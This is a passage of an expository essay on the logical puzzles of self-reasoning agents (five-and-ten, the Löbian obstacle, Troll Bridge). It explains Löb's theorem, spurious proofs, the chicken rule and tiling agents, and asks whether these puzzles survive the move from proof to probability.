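# Do the Puzzles of Self-Reasoning Agents Survive the Move from Proof to Probability?

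## The question, and the logic and decision theory behind it

A self-reasoning agent is a decision-maker that appears in its own model of the world. Most of decision theory describes simpler agents. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and knows it only through the screen and the controller. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the presses with the best results. Emmy lives inside the environment she wants to improve. She is not given such a function, and her own action is a fact about the environment that she might work out in advance, like any other fact.

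Around 2010 researchers began to build exact models of agents in Emmy's position. Each agent was a computer program that searched for mathematical proofs about its own behaviour and acted on what it found. These agents failed at very easy tasks, and three puzzles came out of the work. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and some of these programs take the $5. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent from proving that a successor with the same logic, even an exact copy, proves only truths. In Troll Bridge, a troll blows up a bridge only if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as inconsistent logic.

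The puzzles may come from our understanding of agency. Perhaps nobody knows what it means for a part of the world to choose, and any exact model would expose the confusion. Or they may come from the mathematics. Formal proof systems are limited in what they can prove about themselves, and an agent that reasons by proof inherits those limits, whether or not they have anything to do with choosing. One way to tell is to change the mathematics and see whether the puzzles remain. Starting in 2013, researchers did this by replacing proofs with probabilities over logical sentences. Logical induction, introduced in 2016, is a procedure that assigns probabilities to such sentences roughly as a betting market would.

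Researchers have disagreed about whether better mathematics solves the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), grant that nobody has a satisfying account of how to reason about impossible choices, but they call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", partly because human beings cope with it tolerably well. According to an unsigned entry on Löb's theorem at LessWrong, a web forum where much of this work appeared, the theorem was probably a major focus of agent research from about 2011 to 2016 and mattered much less once logical induction arrived. That is one impression, but it fits the view that better mathematics solves the problem. Demski and Garrabrant, writing after logical induction, think the move to probabilities does not make an agent's choices reliably reasonable. The case interests them because it exposes a confusion about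 what the consequences of an action are, not because they fear that future machines will stumble by knowing their own actions in advance. The confusion remains even when an agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger pile of money.

### Provable and true

All three puzzles run on one theorem of mathematical logic, and the theorem concerns the gap between what is provable and what is true.

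The agents discussed here use Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axiom system for the natural numbers, as their logic. "PA proves φ" means that a finite chain of deductions leads from PA's axioms to the sentence φ. An agent can use arithmetic to reason about itself because Kurt Gödel found a way to code sentences and proofs as numbers, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. Programs can be coded the same way. For every sentence φ there is an arithmetical sentence, written □φ, that is true exactly when PA proves φ.

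So □φ means that PA has a proof of φ, which is a different claim from φ itself. Anyone who accepts PA's axioms as true will accept that whatever PA proves is true, and so will accept □φ → φ for every φ. The converse, φ → □φ, does not hold for every φ if PA is consistent, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem then gives a true sentence that PA does not prove.

Let ⊥ stand for a falsehood such as 0 ≠ 0. PA is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, so the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses PA's consistency in PA's own language. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that **if PA is consistent, PA does not prove ¬□⊥**.

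The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* argues that it matters little in itself that a theory cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including its own consistency, so such a proof would be worthless as evidence. The inability matters more for claims about other theories. If PA does not prove its own consistency, it does not prove the consistency of any theory that contains it either, which is awkward for an agent that wants to vouch for a cleverer one. Also, because PA does not prove ¬□⊥, adding □⊥ to PA as an axiom gives a consistent theory (assuming that PA is consistent), although the new axiom is false. A reasoner confined to PA therefore cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent.

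### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that PA proves H ↔ □H. Does PA prove H? Martin Löb's answer three years later, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets in its history, went well beyond the question:

**If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA already proves φ.**

Henkin's sentence meets the condition by construction, so PA proves it. Graham Priest (2021), in an essay for *Inference*, explains why the general result should surprise us. If the axioms are sound, every sentence of the form □φ → φ is true, but PA proves such a sentence only when it also proves φ.

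The proof needs three facts about the box, which logicians call the derivability conditions.

- **D1.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. (A proof is a finite object, and checking it is a computation.)
- **D2.** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). (Put the two proofs end to end and add one line.)
- **D3.** PA proves □φ → □□φ. (This is D1 again, this time as a theorem of PA. The full argument takes about a dozen pages.)

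Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ.

1. Gödel's diagonal lemma, the standard device for self-reference, supplies a sentence S for which PA proves S ↔ (□S → φ). In effect S amounts to "if S is provable, then φ".
2. Take the left-to-right half, S → (□S → φ). By D1 it has a provable box, and two uses of D2 turn this into □S → (□□S → □φ).
3. D3 gives □S → □□S. Hence PA proves □S → □φ.
4. The supposition was that PA proves □φ → φ. Hence PA proves □S → φ.
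5. By step 1, □S → φ is equivalent to S. Hence PA proves S.
6. By D1, PA proves □S. With step 4, PA proves φ.

The first three steps hold for any φ whatever. The supposition enters at step 4, and the rest follows at once.

Curry's paradox has the same structure. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose C is true. Then what C states holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if C is true, Santa Claus exists, which is C itself. So C is true, and Santa Claus exists. Replacing "true" with "provable" turns this argument into Löb's proof. With truth, the step from "φ is true" to φ is allowed for every φ, which leads to absurdity. PA proves the step from "φ is provable" to φ only when φ is already a theorem, so the result is harmless.

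Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove ⊥. PA also proves Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ, so an agent that reasons in PA can use the theorem in its own deliberations.

The six steps use only the diagonal lemma and D1 to D3, so Löb's theorem holds for any predicate that meets those conditions. It still applies if the box is read as "is certain" instead of "is provable", as long as certainty obeys the same three rules. A new notion of belief avoids the theorem when it breaks one of those rules.

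Priest would change a different part of the mathematics. Since every □φ → φ is true, he argues, one should want an arithmetic that proves them all, and such systems exist. They contain contradictions without proving everything, but they give up modus ponens, the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". An agent that plans by chaining sentences of the form "if I do this, that follows" could hardly do without that step. The researchers who worked on agents kept classical logic and turned to probability.

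### The action one will not take

This matters only to a decision-maker that has to reason about its own output. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) explains why an agent in Emmy's position has to. A procedure that works out the utility that would follow from each available action and takes the best is harder to specify than it looks. If the procedure is deterministic and part of a deterministic world, it will take exactly one action. To evaluate the others, somebody has to describe a world in which the procedure does something it does not do.

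*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) states the difficulty in terms of an agent's decision function f and a problem x, where f(x) = b. When the agent considers the alternative c, it asks what would happen if f(x) = c. But f is a fixed function, so f(x) = c is false in the same way that 2 + 2 = 5 is.

In PA, as in ordinary mathematics, an "if … then" sentence counts as true whenever its first half is false. Suppose that an agent's program makes it turn left at a fork. Then "if the agent turns right, it finds a fortune" and "if the agent turns right, it finds nothing" are both true, and if PA proves that the agent turns left, it proves both of them too. A program that compares its options by looking for proofs of such sentences may find one that is true but useless for deciding what to do.

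Demski and Garrabrant point out that whoever writes down a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole, and can try different agents in the hole. For that person, "what if it turned right?" has an obvious answer. The agent has no such view of itself, and most of its difficulty is in finding the hole. The writer's outside view is part of why people are tempted to reply that the agent should simply decide before it finds out what it will decide, or that no real machine can be sure of its own hardware.

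### Conditional and counterfactual expectation

Decision theorists have two standard ways to put a number on an action, and both run into this trouble.

The conditional expectation of an action a is the utility that one expects on learning that one takes a. It weights each possible utility u by the conditional probability

P(U = u | a) = P(U = u and a) / P(a).

The counterfactual expectation of an action a is the utility one would expect if one were to take a. It weights each utility u by the probability of the sentence "if I were to do a, the utility would be u". Gibbard and Harper (1981) called such sentences counterfactuals and gave the classic treatment of conditional and counterfactual expectation in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. Evidential decision theory is the rule that one should choose the action with the highest conditional expectation, and causal decision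 theory uses counterfactual expectation instead.

The two usually agree. The standard case where they disagree is Newcomb's problem, given here with the numbers from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. You may take a closed box alone, or both the closed box and a transparent one that holds £1,000. Last night a predictor put £1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take it alone, and otherwise left it empty. You are 95% confident that she predicted correctly. Your conditional expectation is 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 for one box and 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000 for two, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. A causal decision theorist replies that your choice can't change what is in the closed box. If q is the probability that it holds the million, one box is worth 1,000,000q and two boxes are worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so two boxes are better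 whatever q is. Philosophers still disagree about the problem after more than fifty years.

Both sides of that dispute prefer $10 to $5. The self-reasoning agent's problem comes earlier, in calculating the values to compare. If an agent is certain that it will not do a, then P(a) = 0 and the conditional probability above is 0/0. Requiring the agent to always keep a little doubt about its actions makes the fraction defined, but it may be a poor guide. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that almost certainly takes a bad action and would take the good one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. Conditional on the good action, the agent is broken, so the good action looks bad. The calculation correctly treats the good action as evidence of damage, but that is not a reason to avoid it.

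Counterfactual expectation seems better suited, since the agent is asking "what would happen if I did a?" Judea Pearl's causal graphs offer one way to answer this, which is to find the node that represents the agent's action, cut the links from its causes, and set it to a. This assumes that a single node represents the action. In an accurate description of a computer, the action arises from a great many transistors, and nobody has a general rule for where to cut.

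Another approach is Robert Stalnaker's 1968 analysis of "if it were …" sentences, which counts such a sentence as true if its second half holds in the nearest possible world where its first half holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that the sentence also counts as true when its first half holds in no possible world. If an agent's code settles its action, any other action is mathematically impossible, so every counterfactual about that action comes out true, both that it leads to a fortune and that it leads to an empty road. Moving from "if I do" to "if I were to do" therefore doesn't help. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that most existing accounts of counterfactuals are of no use for these agents, which need counterlogicals, a way to reason about what logic rules out. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent need not handle impossibilities in general,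 only narrow questions such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's algorithm had a different output. That may well be easier, but they offer no method for it.

### What can happen to a puzzle

In its original form, each of the three puzzles is an argument with some steps about the agent's design and others about provability. We can recheck these steps after replacing provability with probability, and there are three possible outcomes.

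The step that made the agent fail may no longer be valid. Degrees of belief might, for example, violate one of the derivability conditions, so that nothing like Löb's theorem applies to them. The puzzle would then be a fact about formal proof, with little bearing on agency.

The old argument may also break down while the agent still fails for a different reason. This is the hardest outcome to interpret. If two different formalisms give the same wrong answer, that suggests a gap in our understanding of choice, such as the lack of a theory of counterfactuals. But the new mathematics may have introduced its own defect, and the agreement may be partly coincidence. We have to examine the new cause before drawing conclusions from the shared failure.

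The same argument may instead go through line by line, with "the agent is certain that" replacing "PA proves that". In that case the argument never depended on proofs, and we would suspect something the two versions share, perhaps the agent's rule for choosing or some piece of logic that both formalisms kept.

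## Five-and-ten for agents that act on proofs, 2010 to 2016

### A program that looks for proofs

In August 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, published the first exact model of an agent that acts on proofs. Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) describes a deterministic program, world(), that calls a deterministic agent program, agent(), and returns a utility. The agent has the source code of both programs. It searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, of sentences of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u". It then takes the action with the largest u that it found.

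Slepnev tried the agent on Newcomb's problem. His world program puts the million in the closed box if agent() returns 1 (take one box) and leaves it empty if agent() returns 2 (take both). The prediction and the choice are two calls to the same function. Short proofs that don't use the code of agent() show that action 1 yields 1,000,000 and action 2 yields 1,000, so the agent takes one box.

Slepnev claimed credit only for the formal model. The idea behind it was updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had proposed on LessWrong in 2009. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) summarises Dai's agent as comparing policies by asking what to expect given that "this algorithm always follows the policy". Slepnev replaced that expectation with proof. A few weeks later, Vladimir Nesov, whose ideas Slepnev had also built on, explained an oddity of the set-up in *Controlling Constant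 Programs* (2010). In an ordinary control problem, the outcome is an explicit function of some control variable, but the program in Slepnev's model takes no inputs. Its output is a fixed number, and the agent has to work out how that number depends on its own decision.

Most of the sentences that this agent proves have a false first half, since agent() returns only one value. Slepnev argued that this is harmless. The sentence with the highest utility comes true because the agent acts on it. The other actions cause no problem either. If PA proved that action 2 was impossible, it would also prove that action 2 yields any given utility. The agent would then take action 2, and PA would have proved something false.

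A commenter soon pointed out that Slepnev's argument shows that the chosen action yields what the agent expects of it, but not that the rejected actions would have yielded what the agent expected of them. In the commenter's example, the world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and the agent relies on a module that gives 99% probability to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and to "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both sentences are then true, the first because the agent never takes action 1. Slepnev agreed that such a module could be completely truthful and evil at the same time, and attributed this to the difference between true and provable sentences. It turned out that provable sentences could mislead an agent in the same way.

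### Taking the $5

LessWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10* has an informal version of the problem. I want as much money as I can get, so if I were to choose the $5, that would have to be because $5 is more than $10, and therefore I should choose the $5. Few people would fall for this. The formal version is harder to dismiss, because every step in it is valid. This is the agent that Demski and Garrabrant use, with its universe:

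```
U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5

A():  search for proofs of sentences of the form
         (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
         with x and y in {0, 5, 10}
      if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10
```

Each program can refer to its own code and to the other's. One would expect the agent to take the $10, because U pays more for it and a proof with x > y looks impossible. Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0", and assume for now that the search finds any proof that exists.

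1. Suppose that PA proves S. The agent finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so it returns 5.
2. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of S true. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of S is an "if … then" sentence with a false first half, and it is true as well. Hence S is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on the code of the two programs, so we can carry them out in PA. Hence PA proves □S → S.
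4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Step 1 only supposes that S has a proof, and by step 4 it has one. The proof shows only that the agent leaves the $10 bill, and from this one can derive any value for taking it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof and stress that more thinking does not correct the mistake. It causes the mistake, because an agent that stops searching early finds no proof and takes the $10 by default, while one that searches long enough proves S.

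The example may look rigged, since this agent takes the $10 by default and needs a proof to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly here. The asymmetry disappears if the agent instead accepts any proof of the payoffs of both actions and takes the action with the higher payoff in that proof. Its choice then depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the true payoffs have a short proof from the definition of U.

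Trying short proofs first doesn't always help. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing the danger, describes a world that gives 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. The agent receives a proof from a separate program and acts on it if it is valid. The program looks for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and every other action yields at most 5. Such a proof would make the agent take action 1, which would make the proved statement true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Slepnev then adds a long computation to the branch that yields 10. The natural proof has to follow this computation to the end, but the spurious proof can ignore it because the agent never enters that branch, so the spurious proof can be shorter. A reasonable-looking search order can therefore lead the agent to the worse action, even if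 nobody designed the proof searcher to be malicious.

Benson-Tilsen worked out how the order matters for agents that go down a list of possible utilities for each action and record the first one that PA proves the action leads to. He showed that such an agent always records either the true utility or the first one on the list. If PA proves a wrong utility for an action, it also proves the right one, and therefore proves that the agent does not take the action. It then proves every utility for that action, including the first on the list.

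Now suppose that the list for the $5 bill starts with 5 and the list for the $10 bill starts with 0. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, the agent records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it doesn't take the $10. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem the agent does not take the $10. The argument works only because the search order is simple enough for PA to reason about. If it worked for every order, one could prove in the same way that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. In this model, the danger comes from the agent's knowledge of which proofs it would find first.

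### Playing chicken

Nesov found a remedy in April 2011, and Slepnev published a proof that it works that December. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program ever stops. The agent uses it only to ask whether PA proves a given sentence. It follows three rules:

1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a immediately.
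2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a utility u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. (If some action has no such u, give up.)
3. Return the action with the highest u.

The first of these is the chicken rule. It makes the agent do whatever PA proves that it will not do.

The rule breaks the five-and-ten argument at its first step, because a proof of S now makes S false instead of true. Suppose PA proves S, so that it proves A() = 10 → U() = 0. PA also proves A() = 10 → U() = 10 directly from the code of U, and so it proves A() ≠ 10. The agent then takes the $10 at once, U returns 10, and S is false. There is no longer a proof of □S → S, so Löb's theorem can't be applied. If PA proves only truths, it doesn't prove S. The only utilities it proves for the two bills are the real ones, and the agent takes the $10.

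Slepnev first wrote that a spurious proof would make the logic inconsistent, then corrected this to "unsound", meaning that the logic would prove something false. If the chicken rule checks the $10 first, this argument only needs PA to be consistent, since PA could follow the agent's code and prove A() = 10 alongside A() ≠ 10. For actions further down the list, it needs the stronger assumption that PA is sound, because the agent might have stopped earlier and PA cannot rule that out.

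The rule limits what the agent can prove about its own choice. It cannot prove that it will take the $10, because PA would then also prove that it won't take the $5, and the rule would make it take the $5. We can predict its choice only because we assume that PA is sound, which PA itself doesn't prove. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge, and he doubts whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. If PA were inconsistent, the rule would also make the agent take whichever action was checked first, regardless of its payoff, and the Troll Bridge problem relies on this.

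There is a short argument that an agent of this sort needs something like the chicken rule. Suppose the agent's code ensures that it doesn't take action a whenever PA proves it won't. PA can verify this, so PA proves □(A() ≠ a) → A() ≠ a. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A() ≠ a, so the agent does not take a, however much utility a would yield. To remain able to choose a, the agent must sometimes take a when PA proves it won't. Benson-Tilsen proved a precise version for his own agents. The only lists that guarantee the best action in every world of his kind begin, for each action, with the highest possible utility. An agent with such a list records the highest possible utility for any action that PA proves it won't take, which is another form of the chicken rule.

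### From the best outcome down

The same idea leads to an agent that needs no separate chicken rule. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), give it as follows, again with an oracle for provability:

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves A() = a → U() = o, return a
return the first action
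```

If PA proved that this agent would not take a, it would also prove that a leads to the best outcome. The agent would check for such a proof in its first round, and would take either a or another action for which PA proves the same thing. So a spurious proof can lead the agent to take an action only if it proves that the action leads to the best outcome. Abram Demski remarked, in a discussion of Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014), that this amounts to an implicit chicken rule. Slepnev could no longer remember why the explicit rule had been necessary. Fallenstein's explanation was that the 2011 agent looked for only one utility per action, so it could stop at a wrong one.

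Provability logic, in which □X means "PA proves X", lets us calculate what this agent does. Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) shows how to turn the programs into formulas. Let T stand for "the agent takes the $10" and W for "the outcome is 10". The universe gives W ↔ T. If the agent tries the $10 bill before the $5 bill, its code gives T ↔ □(T → W). Substituting T for W yields T ↔ □(T → T). The sentence inside the box is a tautology, so PA proves it, and the agent takes the $10.

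Suppose the agent tries the $5 bill first, and let F stand for "the agent takes the $5". Its code gives F ↔ □(F → W), and W is now equivalent to ¬F. Since F → ¬F amounts to ¬F, the agent takes the $5 exactly if PA proves that it won't, or F ↔ □¬F. The solution is F ↔ □⊥, so the agent would take the $5 only if PA were inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the agent moves on and takes the $10.

The agent takes the $10 whichever option it tries first, but the order affects what PA proves about it. If it tries the $5 first, there is no spurious proof about the $5, because PA does not prove ¬□⊥. If it tries the $10 first, PA proves that it takes the $10, hence that it doesn't take the $5, and hence that "if it takes the $5, the outcome is 10". This spurious implication is harmless because the agent has already settled on the $10. Slepnev had claimed that his agents never prove spurious implications,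 and Fallenstein used this case to correct him. In fact, each agent either gets the best possible outcome or proves no spurious implications.

The method extends to any finite number of actions and outcomes. The agent's formulas may mention actions and outcomes only inside boxes, because the agent has to reason about the universe and cannot run it. The universe may run the agent. Under this condition the equations always have a solution, which is unique up to provable equivalence and can be found mechanically. An ordinary computer can therefore work out what these agents would do, although it could not run them, which would require a halting oracle.

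All this holds for worlds where PA proves the outcome of each action. If the outcome involves chance, or depends on a sentence that PA can neither prove nor disprove, the proof search may find nothing, in which case the agent takes its default action.

### When the search has a limit

Slepnev's first agent could run on an ordinary computer, unlike the ones with oracles, because it stopped searching for proofs at a fixed length. He later came to dislike this limit because it was arbitrary. The limit also changes the logic of the five-and-ten argument. Write □ₖφ for "PA has a proof of φ at most k characters long", and let Sₖ be the sentence S for an agent that checks every proof up to that length. The agent's code now gives □ₖSₖ → Sₖ. Löb's theorem requires □Sₖ → Sₖ, which is stronger because a proof of Sₖ might exist but be too long for the agent to find. Real programs may therefore be safe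 from the argument.

They are not, by a bounded version of Löb's theorem due to Andrew Critch. The form needed here applies to a family of sentences φ(k), one for each number k. If PA proves that □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) holds for all large enough k, then PA proves φ(k) for all large enough k. The family Sₖ meets this condition.

We still need to check that the agent can find the proof. A single proof covers all large k, so we can prove Sₖ for a particular k by filling in the number. This adds a length that grows only about as fast as the number of digits in k, much more slowly than the agent's limit k. Above some threshold, the proof of Sₖ therefore fits within the limit, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. Agents with lower limits may avoid this, but only because they don't search far enough.

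The bounded theorem also shows how programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Earlier cooperative programs checked whether the opponent's code was identical to their own, so an extra comment in the code was enough to make them defect. A program called FairBot instead cooperates if it finds a proof, within its length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate. If their limits are generous enough, the bounded theorem implies that such a proof exists, so they do cooperate. The kind of self-fulfilling proof that costs the agent $5 in five-and-ten therefore lets separately written programs cooperate here.

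An agent with a limit can play chicken too, by first searching for proofs that it will avoid some action. This first search must cover longer proofs than the search for consequences. A refutation of A() = 10 combines the spurious proof that the $10 yields 0 with the natural proof that it yields 10, so it is slightly longer than the two together. If the first search covers proofs of that length, it finds a refutation whenever the second search could have found a spurious proof. This version only requires PA to be consistent, because the agent's run is a finite computation that PA can check. The limit of the first search is part of the agent's code, so raising it could lengthen the proofs that the search has to cover. This doesn't happen in five-and-ten, because the natural proofs don't refer to how the agent works.

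### The wrong "if"

A reader may think that five-and-ten is just a translation error. The agent needs to know what would happen if it took the $10, but it uses the "if … then" of logic, which means something different. On this view, Löb's theorem only helps the agent prove the misleading "if … then" sentence.

Soares and Fallenstein offer good evidence for this diagnosis. Suppose a program always outputs Low, in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. If their algorithm looks for the best action available to this program and considers Med before High, it answers Med. PA proves that the program doesn't output Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3. The algorithm avoids this mistake only when it evaluates itself, because then a proof that it won't take an action would make it take that action. It doesn't have a correct account of what would happen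 if a program acted differently. Soares and Fallenstein also point out that we seem to make sense of impossible suppositions in other areas. If someone found that P = NP (roughly, that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), much of the internet's cryptography would fail. It seems that we could still accept this conditional after a proof that P ≠ NP, whereas in formal logic anything would then follow from P = NP.

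Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested two ways for the agent to keep logical implications but ignore the silly ones. The first was to treat an implication as silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its first half. Slepnev answered that he could set new Löbian traps by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. The second was to trust only proofs that don't involve the agent's inner workings, like the natural proofs in Newcomb's problem. Slepnev replied that an agent may have to find its own copies in the universe's code, which requires examining how it works.

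A later proposal on LessWrong replaces the implication. It treats the universe as a program that takes an agent as input. To evaluate the $10 bill, the agent constructs a copy of itself changed to return 10 in this situation, then looks for a proof of what the universe pays that copy. It does the same for the $5 bill. The altered copies do return 10 and 5, so none of the statements it tries to prove has a false premise. The agent proves that one copy gets $10 and the other gets $5, and it takes the $10 whatever order it searches in. Benson-Tilsen had noticed that one could evaluate actions this way if the universe responds only to what the agent does. He did not adopt the method because he wanted to understand agents that recognise other copies of themselves by deduction.

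One reply to the proposal was that it is basically causal decision theory, with the altered copy serving as Pearl's intervention on a causal graph. The proposal solves five-and-ten, but the proof-based approach was meant for other problems as well. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Suppose the agent alters only itself and leaves its twin unchanged. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1, so the agent defects. The twin does the same, and each gets 1. The proof-based agent first looks for a proof that some action leads to 3 and finds none, since the twins always act alike. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates.

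Whoever writes the problem could avoid this by having the universe run the altered copy in both places, but they would then be identifying the twin for the agent. The proof-based agent doesn't need this help, because a proof that it and its twin always agree is enough, even if the two are written in different programming languages.

The proposal leads to a similar loss, as its author acknowledged. Some opponents cooperate only if their cooperation is what makes the other player cooperate. The altered copy cooperates unconditionally, so such an opponent defects against it, and the repaired agent, seeing this, defects too. The author considered this acceptable because in most situations there is no visible difference between reliably making a choice and having committed to it in advance. But the difference is visible and can decide the outcome when other agents can read an agent's code, as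 in the problems that first led Slepnev and Nesov to proofs.

Soares and Fallenstein also considered a compromise, a graph like Pearl's in which a node can stand for an algorithm, so that changing the node changes every copy. The agent would have to recognise which physical processes run the same algorithm. It would also need a rule for how changing one algorithm affects similar algorithms that aren't copies, such as that of an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time. They had no such rule, and they left open whether a satisfactory general method exists.

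## Why a proof-based agent cannot trust its successor

### An agent that builds an agent

In five-and-ten, the agent only had to choose between two bills. In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that can rewrite its own program or build a second agent to finish its job. The agent has a goal G and takes an action only after proving that the action leads to G. It wants to build a successor with the same goal and the same rule. An agent design tiles if agents of that design approve of successors of the same design, so that one can follow another like identical tiles on a floor.

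If the agent could predict everything its successor would do, it could check each action itself before approving the successor. But an agent usually builds a successor because the successor will be faster or cleverer, or will know things that its builder doesn't know yet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopt the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who argued that nobody can foresee in detail what a much cleverer mind would do. We can still know something about such a mind, just as a weak chess player can be confident that a strong program will win without being able to guess its next move.

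So the agent has to reason about its successor in general terms. It knows that the successor will act only on proofs, and it wants to conclude that whatever the successor does will be fine.

### The derivation

Act₁(b) means that the agent takes action b, and Act₂(b) means that the successor takes action b. We assume that the language of PA has been extended to describe these events and G.

1. The agent's rule allows it to build the successor only if PA proves that building it leads to G.
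2. The agent has read the successor's code, so PA proves that the successor follows the rule. For every action b, PA proves Act₂(b) → □(Act₂(b) → G).
3. Assume that PA also proves that the successor, once built, will take some action. The agent does not know which one.
4. The agent can now conclude that the successor will take an action for which "this action leads to G" has a proof. It still has to conclude that the action does lead to G. Since it can't tell which action this will be, it needs PA to prove, for every b, □(Act₂(b) → G) → (Act₂(b) → G).
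5. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this sentence for some b, then PA already proves Act₂(b) → G.
6. PA would therefore have to prove that every action open to the successor leads to G, including burning down the workshop. The successor also reasons in PA and could find the same proofs, so its rule would let it do anything.

If PA is sound and cannot independently rule out the bad actions, it doesn't prove all these sentences. The agent then lacks the proof it needs and does not build the successor, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

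Anyone who accepts that PA proves only truths can see that a successor that acts on PA's proofs will only do things that lead to G. The agent cannot use this argument because PA does not prove that it proves only truths. The agent has the same problem trusting an exact copy of itself, or its own program running tomorrow. Using a stronger logic doesn't help if the successor uses it too, since Löb's theorem also holds for that logic.

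The obstacle appears even when no action is delegated. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that may perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same logic, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine still can't act, because it has learned only that A is provable. It has to check every line of the proof, although it already knows the check will succeed. The same problem can arise without an assistant, when the machine has a short proof that a proof of A exists but the proof of A is too long for it to write down.

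One could repair these cases by telling the machine that "A is provable" counts as permission whenever A does. Weaver gives two cases in which this isn't enough. In the first, the machine needs to prove that A(n) holds for every number n, where A(n) is "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". PA proves that every instance is provable. If n is not such a code, a finite check confirms it, and if n is such a code, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. But the general statement is PA's consistency, which PA does not prove. So the machine knows that it could prove every instance, but it still lacks the general statement. In the second case, the machine has proved "either A is true or A is provable". It should act whichever half is true, but it has proved neither.

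### Weaker logics and a movable number

An obvious way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker logic. Let PA₁ be PA together with □φ → φ for every φ, where the box means provability in PA. Let PA₂ be PA₁ together with the corresponding statements about provability in PA₁, and so on. An agent that uses PA₃ can approve a successor that uses PA₂. The sentences it needs at step 4 are axioms of PA₃, and Löb's theorem does not apply to them because they are about provability in PA₂, not PA₃. The successor can in turn build an agent that uses PA₁, which can build one that uses PA, but the agent that uses PA cannot approve a successor in this way.

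Under this approach, each agent can prove less than its builder, the starting logic fixes the number of generations, and no agent can approve a successor that can prove as much as it can. An agent that rewrites itself in order to improve would therefore be able to prove less after each rewrite.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also contains two constructions that never run out. In both, as Weaver describes them, every agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. One is parametric polymorphism, an idea of Benja Fallenstein's. It adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for some natural number that the axioms don't specify. For every formula φ(κ) it also adds the axiom

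κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where the box now means provability in the enlarged logic. An agent that uses this logic can rely on its own theorems provided that it lowers κ by one. Löb's theorem is about □φ → φ, with the same sentence on both sides, so it does not make these axioms absurd.

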